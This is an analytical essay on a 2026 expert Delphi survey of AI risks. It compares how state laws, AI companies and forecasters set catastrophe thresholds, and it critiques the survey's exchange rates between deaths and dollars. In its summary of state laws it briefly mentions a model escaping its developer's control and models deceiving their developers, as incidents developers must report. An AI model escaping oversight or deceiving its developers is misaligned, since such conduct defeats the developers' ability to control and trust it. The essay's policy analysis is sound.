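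Experts expected pragmatic mitigations to help with every risk, lowering mean severity by 0.36 to 0.53 points. The chance of catastrophic harm from misalignment dropped by eight percentage points to 9%. The chance of catastrophic harm stayed above 10% for five risks: environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%), and the three with 11% or 12% in the table. Saeri and colleagues suggest that mitigations may be more effective against the worst risks or already under way, but that high ratings also have more room to fall. Some of the reduction may also reflect how people choose numbers. One expert noticed that the panel's answers on overreliance shifted by about five points between the scenarios and wondered how much bias influenced such round figures.

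In the experts' ratings, all 24 risks still had at least a 5% chance of catastrophic harm with mitigations in place. That count includes AI welfare, the possible mistreatment of AI systems that can suffer, and the researchers advise against taking its rating at face value. The scale fit this risk poorly because none of the ten harm areas covered harm to AI systems, so the researchers told experts to use the column for human and civil rights and adjust it where appropriate. Several experts said their ratings reflected confusion about the question, so the researchers left the risk out of their main figures. One rater thought it more than 99.999% likely that the risk as described was nothing.

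### The chance of at least one catastrophe

Eighteen risks each had an estimated chance of 10% or more of causing a catastrophe by 2030. If each chance were exactly 10% and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%.

Saeri and colleagues say that the ratings do not support this conclusion, because they never asked experts for the joint probability and catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated. The risks also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and a race between developers could have led to the system's release too early. One pandemic might then contribute to the catastrophic probability of three risks. In the extreme case, every catastrophe from a less likely risk would also be a catastrophe from the most likely one, and the chance of at least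 one would be only 21.5%, the figure for dangerous capabilities.

The true figure could be anywhere between these figures, or above 85%, because several of the 18 risks scored well over 10%. Asking the experts one more question, about the chance of a catastrophe from any AI risk, would have narrowed the range considerably.

### Severity and concern

The researchers also showed all 272 experts the full list of 24 risks and asked each to choose up to three that concerned them most over the same five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first (26.8% of experts), followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities and loss of consensus reality, in which people no longer share a basic picture of the facts, tied for fourth at 21.6% each.

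Only three of these five are also among the five most severe risks. The largest gap the researchers mention is for overreliance and unsafe use of AI, which ranked 8th as a concern but 20th by severity.

The whole panel chose its top concerns, but only the 111 experts who claimed expertise in overreliance could rate its severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have chosen risks outside their own field because those risks were prominent, or may have cared about harms that the scale did not fully capture.

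The scale probably explains part of the difference. The definition of overreliance includes emotional dependence on AI, a loss of autonomy and weaker social ties, which don't fit naturally into any of the ten harm areas. One expert who chose overreliance as a top concern described a gradual erosion of human judgment that would be extremely hard to reverse. This harm has no obvious death toll or financial cost, so a rater would first have to translate it into suicides, medical errors or lost money. The researchers acknowledge that their thresholds may be easier to picture for security risks than for gradual social change.

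The list of concerns isn't necessarily more accurate than the severity ranking. Experts can vote for a risk as a top-three concern without estimating its harm, so a familiar problem can attract votes without being especially dangerous. But an organisation that divided its budget using only the severity ranking would put overreliance near the bottom, partly because the scale has no suitable column for it.

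### Are the percentages too high?

Saeri and colleagues recruited AI risk specialists because ordinary forecasters lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart. They acknowledge that specialists may be worse at assigning probabilities. In research on long-range forecasting, subject experts have often assigned much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions.

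Probabilities from forecasting tournaments are much lower, at 0.01–0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. Much of the difference may come from the definition, because one of those tournaments defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths, compared with a million deaths or $100 billion in the Delphi study. The researchers also describe their results as consistent, within a factor of ten, with estimates from forecasting platforms, and cite a question about 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss. That question has a much lower threshold for deaths and a higher one for money, so the agreement is hard to interpret. Neither comparison shows whether the panel was well calibrated.

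### Would a 10% chance be "intolerable"?

Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable", which would probably make mitigation mandatory. They cite the Bureau of Reclamation's guidelines for protecting the public and Snorteland's account of the US Army Corps of Engineers' tolerable-risk guidelines, both of which are about American dams.

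Dam engineers usually express such limits as the chance that a particular dam fails in a given year, or as the expected number of deaths per year. The Delphi result, a 10% chance over five years, converts to about 2.1% a year if the chance is the same every year. That is about 200 times a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, for example. If the catastrophe killed a million people, a 2.1% chance would also mean an average of about 21,000 deaths a year. A dam regulator would be very unlikely to accept either figure.

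However, an expert could have arrived at the 10% by thinking of a $100 billion financial loss in which nobody dies, or of a global loss of privacy, so it is not a probability of a million deaths. A limit on deaths cannot be used to judge whether those outcomes are tolerable, and the survey did not collect the probability of mass death separately.

The scope also differs, because a limit for a dam applies to one structure, while the panel judged all the harm a type of AI risk might cause worldwide. If a country had 1,000 independent dams, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a year, the chance of at least one failure that year would be nearly 10%, although every dam met the limit. A high total risk can therefore be compatible with acceptable individual risks. But a dam failure would usually kill far fewer than a million people, so this does not make the AI figure reassuring.

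Dam engineers can study a structure, its foundations and past floods, whereas the Delphi percentages summarise what experts believe. The researchers caution against reading them as calibrated frequencies. The ratings are a good reason to investigate the risks and spend money on reducing them, but they do not show that AI has failed a dam-safety test, because nobody has measured AI's risk in the same units.

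### How the summaries describe "catastrophic"

The claim about intolerable risk is stronger in the paper's conclusion and public summary than in its discussion section. The discussion section refers to "many" frameworks, while the conclusion refers to "most". MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the public summary of the study, refers to "most established" frameworks and drops the word "likely" from the claim that the risk would trigger mandatory mitigation. Two documents from one branch of engineering in one country are weak support for any of these versions.

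The definition of "catastrophic" has changed less. The paper's abstract gives more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss as examples, and the executive summary adds civilisation-scale intangible harm. MIT uses a similar definition below its headline finding, but the headline states only that 18 of 24 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes. "Carry" makes the probability sound like a measured property of the risks, though the next sentence attributes it to experts' judgment. Someone who reads only the headline will probably think of mass death and not learn that financial loss alone could qualify.

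*These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Burnham's article about the study for MIT's business school, defines catastrophic outcomes as harms that include "the potential for" more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible damage. The phrase "the potential for" broadens the definition, because events that could kill a million people are much more common than events that do. A new virus that doctors contain after ten deaths might meet her definition, but its death toll would only be "substantial" on the experts' scale. Burnham also quotes Peter Slattery, one of the study's lead researchers, who said that experts thought these things worth attention now, but that the team was not claiming they would definitely happen.

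## Which thresholds do laws, companies and forecasters use?

Under California law, an AI risk can be catastrophic if it threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. A forecasting tournament on threats to humanity counted an event as a catastrophe only if it killed more than 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people. Companies and researchers often use the same terms for thresholds between these two, so the probability of a "catastrophe" is hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

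### One definition in three states

California enacted SB 53, its law on the most advanced AI models, in September 2025. The law, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control.

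New York's RAISE Act originally used a different definition, "critical harm", which began at 100 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion in damage. An amendment replaced that term with California's "catastrophic risk", according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment's wording, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), is almost identical to SB 53's. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and the amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect in January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

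Illinois's governor signed a similar law in July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same two thresholds, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes its definition as consistent with the other two states' definitions. Three states now use 50 people and $1 billion, but this is weak evidence that the numbers are right, because two of the states adopted a definition that California had already written.

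California lowered the casualty threshold in SB 53 during drafting. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes an earlier version with a threshold of more than 100 people, and a later Assembly analysis gives more than 50. The $1 billion threshold stayed the same, so the change doubled the implied dollar equivalent of one casualty. The legislature's findings mention AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control but give no reason for either threshold, and New York's findings don't explain its thresholds either.

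From 2027, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend annual updates to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", so that they keep up with the technology and international standards. The requirement doesn't cover the definition of "catastrophic risk", so nobody has to regularly review whether its thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion are still appropriate. New York's regulator may recommend changes to any part of that state's law in its annual reports, which begin in 2028.

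The thresholds determine which risks a company has to plan for. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and summarise their assessments when they release a new model. The threshold for reporting actual incidents is much lower. If a developer loses control of a model and one person is injured, it must report the incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Developers must also report some cases in which a model deceives them, even if nobody is hurt.

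The legislators set numerical thresholds for severity but not for probability. A risk has to be "foreseeable and material", and the laws attach no percentage to either term. Two companies could agree that a model might help someone kill 60 people and still disagree about whether a 1 in 10,000 chance is material, just as the intelligence officials agreed on "a serious possibility" but had different odds in mind.

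### Company definitions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. These thresholds are rough, but taken literally they begin at about 2,000 people and about $200 billion.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said this framework was still the foundation of its approach and published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit new legal requirements, including California's. The new document's definition of systemic risk includes "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm". This wording closely resembles SB 53's, but the Preparedness Framework sets a much higher threshold for "severe harm". An attack that killed 300 people would exceed California's threshold but fall well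 short of OpenAI's. OpenAI must still assess the risk of such an attack, because the law applies regardless of the company's internal rules.

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophic risk, nearly the same numbers that OpenAI used for a different term. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 set lower thresholds. It defined a "catastrophic malicious use event" as one causing more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage through weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure.

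*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced the third version of Google DeepMind's framework. It sets capability levels at which a model may create a heightened risk of "severe harm", but doesn't define that harm by a number of deaths or a sum of money. A practical argument for omitting numbers is that evaluators can test whether a model helps a novice with a dangerous laboratory procedure, but not whether the resulting attack would kill 900 people or 9,000. But without them, an outsider cannot tell whether Google DeepMind would regard 100 deaths as severe.

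### Researchers and forecasters

Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković offered an early definition of a global catastrophe in the introduction to *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). They counted an event that causes 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses, such as an influenza pandemic, but not one that causes 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in losses, such as a major earthquake. They left the cut-off between these levels vague because they saw no need yet for a precise one.

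That was enough for a book that had to choose its topics. It would not work for a survey, because a rater who expected a million deaths would not know which level to choose. It also does little to support the $100 billion threshold that Saeri and colleagues based partly on work of this kind, because it fits a $1 trillion threshold equally well.

Forecasters need a more clearly defined event. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where specialists and superforecasters estimated threats to humanity, Karger and colleagues (2023) defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, with no alternative dollar threshold. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The epidemic counts whether or not AI contributed, so nobody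 has to prove that AI helped cause it. The researchers assessed AI's effect by looking at how much the forecast probability rose if AI systems reached certain capabilities.

Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, has a question titled *AI causes 1K deaths or $200B loss?* (2024). The question requires AI to be the cause, so whoever resolves it may have to decide how much of a disaster to attribute to AI.

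The table lists these definitions roughly in order of their thresholds for people. The 2026 Delphi study is included for comparison.

| Source | Term or event | People | Money | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | or more than $1B | None |
| xAI (2025) | Catastrophic malicious use event | More than 100 deaths | or more than $1B | None |
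| Metaculus | AI-caused deaths or loss | 1,000 deaths | or $200B | None in the title |
| OpenAI | Severe harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured | or hundreds of billions of dollars | None |
| Anthropic (2023) | Catastrophic risk | Thousands of deaths | or hundreds of billions of dollars | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Human-caused epidemic | More than 100,000 deaths | No threshold | Per year |
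| 2026 Delphi study | Catastrophic harm | More than 1 million deaths | or $100B | 2025–2030 |
| Bostrom and Ćirković | Global catastrophe | 10 million deaths; 10,000 is too few | or $10T; $10B is too little | None |
| Tournament | Catastrophe | More than 10% of humanity | No threshold | Deaths within five years, by dates such as 2030 |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Severe harm | No number | No number | None |

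A stronger word does not always mean a higher threshold. OpenAI's "severe" harm requires about 40 times as many casualties as California's "catastrophic" risk. An incident that killed 60 people would be "catastrophic" under California's definition but "substantial" on the 2026 Delphi study's scale, two levels below "catastrophic".

Every definition with both a human and a financial threshold joins them with "or", so an event has to meet only one. Under California's definition, a cyberattack that costs $2 billion and injures nobody is catastrophic, and so is a poisoning that kills 500 people but does little damage to property.

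Because either casualties or financial losses can be enough to meet these definitions, it is often impossible to rank two of them by severity. The 2026 Delphi study's catastrophic threshold for deaths is about 500 times as high as OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, but its financial threshold is lower, at $100 billion compared with at least $200 billion. A disaster that kills 50,000 people meets only OpenAI's definition, while a $150 billion loss without casualties meets only the Delphi study's.

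### Adjusting a probability to another threshold

Two probabilities are comparable only if they cover the same length of time. In the biological risk study, the median expert put the chance of the epidemic at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% a year if AI systems matched a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. If the yearly chance stays constant, these figures become about 1.5% and 7.3% over five years, the period used in the 2026 Delphi study. The state laws cannot be converted this way because they contain neither a period nor a probability.

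The thresholds then have to match as well. A higher threshold gives a lower probability, but how much lower depends on how quickly large disasters become rarer as their size increases. A common assumption is a power law, in which the probability that harm H exceeds an amount x is

P(H > x) = C · x⁻ᵃ

Here C is a constant and a is a positive number that describes how steeply the curve falls. Dividing the probability at one threshold by the probability at another removes C, so if the higher threshold is r times the lower one, its probability is smaller by a factor of rᵃ. An event at a threshold ten times as high is a tenth as likely when a is 1, but about a third as likely when a is 0.5, so very large disasters account for a bigger share of the total when a is smaller.

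| Change in threshold | Ratio | Probability divided by, if a = 0.5 | Probability divided by, if a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100B to $200B | 2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 100,000 to 1 million deaths | 10 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 1 million to 800 million deaths | 800 | 28 | 800 |
| 1,000 to 1 million deaths | 1,000 | 32 | 1,000 |

The values 0.5 and 1 are only illustrations, because there are no records of AI disasters from which to estimate a. A power law may also have the wrong shape. Some people expect a system beyond human control to either do limited damage or kill nearly everyone. On that view, a disaster that killed a million people would probably go on to kill 800 million, so the probabilities of reaching those two death tolls would be almost equal.

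### The tournament comparison

Saeri and colleagues point out that the low tournament estimates for 2030 (0.01–0.35%) refer to 800 million deaths, not 1 million. The power law can be used to estimate how much that difference could affect the probabilities.

A 10% chance of more than a million deaths implies a 0.35% chance of more than 800 million if a is 0.5, and a 0.0125% chance if a is 1. These are almost exactly the two ends of the tournament range, so the panels may have agreed and differed only in their definitions, though the match doesn't prove this.

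The match proves little, because some value of a can account for almost any gap of this kind. If the starting point is the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities instead of 10%, a has to be about 0.62 to reach 0.35% and about 1.15 to reach 0.01%. Each value of a also implies how often an AI disaster that kills a million people goes on to kill 800 million, which is one time in 28 when a is 0.5 and one in 800 when a is 1. The Delphi study did not include a question about how often its experts thought this would happen.

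The tournament allows a rough estimate of a, because participants also forecast human extinction. Extinction means about 8 billion deaths, ten times the threshold for a catastrophe. For the period to 2100, the median AI specialist gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 3% chance of extinction from AI. The second figure is a quarter of the first, which corresponds to an a of about 0.6. Superforecasters gave 2.13% and 0.38%, which correspond to an a of about 0.75.

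The specialists gave the 0.35% estimate for 2030, and the superforecasters gave the 0.01% estimate. Converting each estimate with that group's own value of a gives roughly 20% for a million deaths for the specialists, close to the highest ratings in the 2026 Delphi study, and about 1.5% for the superforecasters. If these conversions are roughly right, different definitions could explain most of the gap between the two groups of specialists, but superforecasters would still be far less worried.

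This calculation applies answers about the whole century to the years before 2030, and it extends the curve from hundreds of millions of deaths down to one million, where the forecasters gave no estimates. It still rules out some combinations. If a were 1, the specialists' 0.35% would become an impossible 280%, so their curve cannot be that steep all the way between the two thresholds.

A bigger problem is that the Delphi percentages also cover catastrophes without mass death. Suppose only 2 of the 21.5 percentage points for dangerous capabilities came from scenarios with more than a million deaths, and the rest came from financial losses, authoritarian rule and other harms. Only those 2 points would be comparable with the tournament. With an a of 0.5, they convert to a 0.07% chance at the threshold of 800 million deaths, a fifth of the specialists' estimate. The Delphi panel would then consider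 deaths on that scale less likely than the tournament's specialists do, although its published figure is about 60 times as high as theirs.

The questions also differed in scope, because tournament participants estimated the danger from AI as a whole, while the Delphi experts estimated individual risks. An overall figure from the Delphi experts should have been at least as high as their highest figure for a single risk, which would widen the gap.

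Timing also affects the comparison. The tournament took place in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the Delphi study in late 2025. The tournament's participants were looking about eight years ahead instead of five, which by itself should have made their estimates higher. But the Delphi experts had seen three more years of progress in AI, and a formula based on death tolls can't correct for that difference.

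The two studies also combined individual answers differently. The tournament figures are medians, while Saeri and colleagues reported means. If nine experts give a catastrophe a 0.1% chance and the tenth gives it 50%, the median is 0.1% and the mean is about 5%. Because the Delphi experts disagreed so much about catastrophic outcomes, their means may be well above their medians. This difference could matter as much as the difference in thresholds, and it is much easier to check because the researchers have published their data.

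### The Metaculus comparison

The agreement that Saeri and colleagues see with the Metaculus question is loose. A Delphi estimate of 10% would be within a factor of ten of any forecast from 1% to 100%, so only a forecast below 1% would have counted as disagreement.

The thresholds further weaken the claim. If the Delphi estimate's whole 10% came from deaths, the Metaculus forecast for the same causes and period should be at least 10%, and probably much higher, because 1,000 deaths is a much lower threshold. A 2% forecast would then contradict the Delphi estimate, despite being within a factor of ten of it.

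The two numbers fit together poorly under the power law. If a were 0.5, a 10% chance of a million deaths would imply a chance of more than 300% for 1,000 deaths. To keep that chance within 100%, a cannot be higher than one third. At that limit, about one in ten AI disasters with more than 1,000 deaths would kill a million people, which is a very pessimistic view of how disasters grow. Much of the 10% more likely came from other kinds of harm.

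For money, however, the Metaculus threshold is higher, at $200 billion compared with $100 billion in the Delphi study. If there is a 10% chance of losing more than $100 billion, the chance of losing more than $200 billion is about 7% if a is 0.5, and 5% if a is 1. A loss of $150 billion would be catastrophic in the Delphi study but would not count on Metaculus unless it came with at least 1,000 deaths. The same is true of harms that the Metaculus title leaves out, such as a global loss of privacy.

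Suppose Metaculus users also gave a 10% chance. Their forecast would translate to about 0.3% for a million deaths, with an a of 0.5, if they were thinking only of deaths, and to about 14% for a loss of $100 billion if they were thinking only of money. Matching percentages would not show that the two groups agreed, because the same forecast could put Metaculus users slightly above the Delphi panel or about 30 times below it.

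## Are deaths and dollars at the same level equally bad?

If a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year were out of work for a year, they would lose $100 billion in pay. In a comment that Saeri and colleagues published, one expert in the 2026 Delphi study complained that the survey would class this as "catastrophic harm". The expert was right, because the catastrophic level starts at $100 billion for financial loss. For physical harm it starts at a million deaths, so the survey puts the loss of a year's pay for a million people at the same level as a million deaths.

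Dividing a level's money threshold by its death threshold gives the implied exchange rate, the number of dollars that share a level with one death:

implied exchange rate = money threshold ÷ death threshold

For the catastrophic level, $100 billion divided by 1 million deaths is $100,000 per death. The same division works for any definition that has both a dollar threshold and a death threshold.

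| Scale or definition | Money | People | Implied exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 Delphi study, top of "severe" | $10B | 1 million | $10,000 |
| 2026 Delphi study, start of "catastrophic" | $100B | 1 million | $100,000 |
| 2026 Delphi study, start of "severe" | $100M | about 100 | $1M |
| Bostrom and Ćirković | $10T | 10 million | $1M |
| US military standard, 2000 edition | $1M | 1 | $1M |
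| US military standard, 2012 edition | $10M | 1 | $10M |
| xAI (2025) | $1B | 100 | $10M |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | $1B | 50 | $20M |
| OpenAI | about $200B | about 2,000 | about $100M |
| Metaculus | $200B | 1,000 | $200M |

The state laws and OpenAI also count serious injuries, so their rates are in dollars per casualty. Even so, the highest rate in the table is 20,000 times the lowest. Where the rate is low, a fairly small financial loss reaches a level that would otherwise require many deaths.

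The rate also changes within the Delphi scale. "Severe" covers a ten-thousandfold range of deaths but only a hundredfold range of financial losses, so the rate falls from $1 million per death at the bottom of the level to $10,000 at the top. The rate for a catastrophe was also $10,000 in the pilot version, but raising the financial threshold afterwards increased it to $100,000.

### The value of a statistical life

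Governments compare deaths with money using a figure called the value of a statistical life. Economists estimate it from how much money people accept for a small increase in their risk of death, or pay for a small reduction, rather than by asking people what their lives are worth.

Suppose 10,000 workers take a job that adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year, and each wants an extra $1,420 a year to do it. On average, the added risk will kill one of them each year, and together they will receive an extra $14.2 million, which is the value of a statistical life for this group. Researchers estimate amounts like the $1,420 by comparing wages in jobs that are similar except for their danger, or by surveying people about what they would pay for a little more safety.

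The US Department of Transportation currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). Its first value, set in 1993, was $2.5 million, according to the department's *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses* (2008). A later review of empirical studies led the department to adopt $9.1 million for 2012 in its *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life* (2013). It has since adjusted that figure for changes in prices and real incomes.

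At the American value of $14.2 million per life, the Delphi study's $100 billion threshold corresponds to about 7,000 deaths, not 1 million. A million deaths correspond to $14.2 trillion, 142 times that threshold. British officials use a much lower value, roughly £2 million for a road death. But even at one fifth of the American value, $100 billion corresponds to only about 35,000 deaths.

The mismatch is smaller at the lower levels of the Delphi scale. Harm counts as "substantial" at one death or a $1 million financial loss, but one death corresponds to $14.2 million by the department's standard. By that standard, the scale gives money about 14 times too much weight relative to deaths at this level, and 142 times too much at the catastrophic level.

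The catastrophic anchor for financial loss runs from $100 billion to more than $10 trillion. Equating a $10 trillion loss with a million deaths would imply $10 million per death, which is close to the official value. The level therefore includes losses comparable to a million deaths, but it starts at losses a hundred times smaller.

Other definitions come closer to the department's value. The rates for xAI and the 2012 military standard are a little below it, and the state laws' $20 million per casualty is a little above it, though nothing suggests that anyone derived these thresholds from it. The Metaculus question departs from that value in the opposite direction from the Delphi scale. Its $200 billion threshold is equivalent to about 14,000 deaths at the department's value, but its other threshold is 1,000 deaths.

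### Catastrophic through money alone

MIT FutureTech told the experts to rate each risk at the highest level it reached in any harm area, so a risk could be rated catastrophic because of financial losses alone. The exchange rate between deaths and dollars would matter less if the experts had rated the two separately.

The rule can reverse a comparison between fraud and biological weapons. In an invented example, an expert is almost certain that AI-assisted fraud will cost $100 billion over five years without killing anyone, and sees a small chance of an AI-assisted biological attack that kills just over a million people.

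| | Fraud | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's forecast | 95% chance of a $100B loss, 5% chance of a $5B loss | 5% chance of just over 1 million deaths, 95% chance of no harm |
| Chance of catastrophic harm | 95% | 5% |
| Mean severity out of 5 | 4.95 | 1.2 |
| Expected harm, in deaths at $14.2M each | about 6,700 | about 50,000 |

Fraud looks far worse than biological weapons on both of the study's measures, although the expected harm from biological weapons is about seven times as great. A government that divided its budget according to the severity ranking would spend most of it on fraud.

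Some of the real experts reasoned similarly about fraud. One wrote that AI financial scams already exceeded the catastrophic threshold of $20 billion a year, apparently after dividing $100 billion by the survey's five years. Another gave fraud a 5% chance of severe harm, thinking of a criminal who manipulates someone with access to a hospital, power grid or water system. These two experts used different columns, so they were estimating different things.

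The problem affects one of the study's headline results, the 21.0% chance of catastrophic harm that the panel gave to "weapons and cyberattacks", a category that includes biological and nuclear weapons. One expert who rated this category said that cyberattacks already did more economic damage each year than the catastrophic level required. If every rater had agreed, the figure would have been close to 100%. Most presumably doubted that AI caused enough of the damage, or did not apply the money threshold so literally, but the 21.0% still combines fears about weapons with the cost of computer crime.

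The rule also pushes ratings up from the bottom of the scale, because a risk that affects the whole world for five years will almost always pass the lowest threshold in at least one of ten columns. One expert gave no points to "minor" harm from competitive dynamics, even with mitigations, because of documented suicides involving AI chatbots. A single death is enough for "substantial" harm. Another expert, rating overreliance, found negligible and minor harm hard to imagine and pointed out that a lawyer who submits invented citations could easily cost someone $10,000.

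There is a good reason to use the highest level, however. Averaging the ten columns could have given a low score to an epidemic that killed two million people but had no effect on privacy, discrimination or toxic content. But using the highest level makes the result depend heavily on the column with the easiest threshold to pass. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have focused on one harm area at the expense of others, for example because financial harm was easy to quantify.

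### Does "or" mean "equally bad"?

A designer could reply that joining thresholds with "or" doesn't imply that the harms are equally bad. A school may phone a child's parents if the child has a fever or has lost a coat, and nobody would infer that it considers the two equivalent. California's legislators may likewise have decided that companies should plan for an attack that injures 51 people and for one that costs more than $1 billion, without taking a view on which is worse. This defence is convincing for a legal threshold, which only has to determine whether a duty applies.

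The defence is weaker for a survey that ranks risks. On the Delphi scale, 900,000 deaths are "severe" and add 4 to the mean severity calculation, while a $100 billion loss is "catastrophic" and adds 5. This is strange even if outcomes at the same level need not be equally bad, because the scale puts the loss above the deaths. At the Department of Transportation's value, 900,000 deaths correspond to about $12.8 trillion, which is 128 times the $100 billion loss.

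A second reply is that the official value applies only to small risks. A worker who accepts $1,420 for a 1 in 10,000 chance of death would not accept $14.2 million for certain death. The results also become absurd for very large disasters. At $14.2 million each, 8 billion lives would be worth about a thousand times what the world produces in a year, so nobody could pay that sum to save them.

These are good reasons not to treat $14.2 trillion as the true cost of a million deaths, but they do little to support a rate of $100,000 per death. A disaster that kills a million people also destroys families, hospitals and local governments, which if anything makes each death more harmful to the survivors. Anyone defending the Delphi rate would have to argue that a death in a global catastrophe matters about 1/140 as much as a death on an American road.

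Financial loss can also stand for wider disruption. People who lose their jobs and savings may lose their homes or go without medical care, and a government that can't collect taxes may stop paying its police. The catastrophic anchor supports this reading, since it describes "economic collapse to global economic collapse". On this view, the dollar figure only indicates how large an economic disaster has to be to count as catastrophic.

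However, $100 billion is only about 0.1% of what the world produces in a year. Criminals could steal that much over five years without causing what most people would call an economic collapse. An expert who relies on the words will imagine a depression, while one who relies on the dollar figure may think of credit card fraud. The wider reading is harder to defend at the lower levels, which refer to "direct" financial loss and so seem to leave out the consequences. The wording for "severe" even includes "catastrophic loss", although "catastrophic" is the name of the level above.

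Experts can count deaths from an economic crisis under physical harm. The reply about wider disruption is therefore most persuasive for lost homes and livelihoods, which have no column of their own. Those harms may well justify a money threshold lower than $14.2 trillion, but deciding how much lower would require an argument about how many lost livelihoods are as bad as one death.

### The dispute over pricing lives

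Some people think it is wrong to express deaths in money at all, perhaps because they believe that a life has no price or that money and lives are too different to have an exchange rate. The usual answer is that officials can't pay for every safety measure, so they trade lives against money whether or not they publish a figure. Suppose a government spends $50 million on a barrier that should save one life, when the same money would have paid for ten road crossings that would each save one. Nine more people die than necessary, and a published value makes the mistake easier to notice. The Department of Transportation similarly says that it puts costs and benefits in money to demonstrate that it is faithfully carrying out its responsibilities to the public.

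This answer works best when the people who face a risk are also the ones who pay to reduce it. Workers in dangerous jobs receive higher wages, though some may have had little choice of job or not known the danger. Victims of an AI-assisted attack would not have agreed to the risk or been paid for it. In a comment on governance failure, one of the Delphi experts described AI developers' incentives as "privatized profits but socialized harms". A value based on risks people accept for pay may be too low for risks that others impose on them.

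People also disagree about how income should affect these values. Poor people can't pay as much for safety as rich people, so the method produces lower values in poorer countries. The Department of Transportation publishes one national figure, which avoids valuing rich Americans' lives above those of poor Americans, but it raises the figure as real incomes grow. Adjusting for income across countries in the same way would make the death of a farmer in Malawi count for much less than the death of a farmer in Norway.

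A dollar total doesn't reflect how much the people who lose the money suffer. If 100 million poor households lost $1,000 each, the loss would reach the same threshold as if a few hundred investors lost $100 billion between them, although the households would suffer far more. Counting deaths avoids this problem because every death adds one to the total.

US agencies have also disagreed about age. In April 2024, the Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance that valued the lives of people under 18 at twice the adult figure, or up to about $26 million, according to PolicyRisk. In February 2026, the commission withdrew the guidance and returned to a single value for all ages. Its Federal Register notice (2026) cites the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who wrote in 2023 that there was "no sound rationale" for the commission's proposed approach.

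Under the 2024 guidance, $100 billion would have corresponded to about 7,700 adult deaths at $13 million each, or about 3,850 deaths of children. If every death has the same value, the victims' ages make no difference, as in the Delphi scale's physical column. Some people would consider this the only fair way to count deaths, while others would point out that a child loses more years of life than an 80-year-old.

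Any row with both a death threshold and a money threshold implies an exchange rate, so a survey designer who dislikes all of these values still has to choose one. The designer can avoid this by having experts rate the two harms separately, or by asking them explicitly how they would weigh one against the other.

### Anchors without numbers

Most of the Delphi scale's harm areas have no calculable exchange rate because their anchors are descriptions rather than numbers. But these descriptions, such as those for democratic norms, share levels with deaths and dollars, so they still imply comparisons.

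| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1M | Election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns |
| Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1M to $100M | Systematic voter suppression, weakened democratic institutions |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100M to $10B | Breakdown of democratic institutions, authoritarian takeover |
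| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100B or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

An authoritarian takeover of a country is at the same level as a $100 million loss, which corresponds to about seven deaths at the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life. Interference in a national election is at the same level as a $10,000 theft. Probably few of the experts would have agreed with these comparisons if asked directly.

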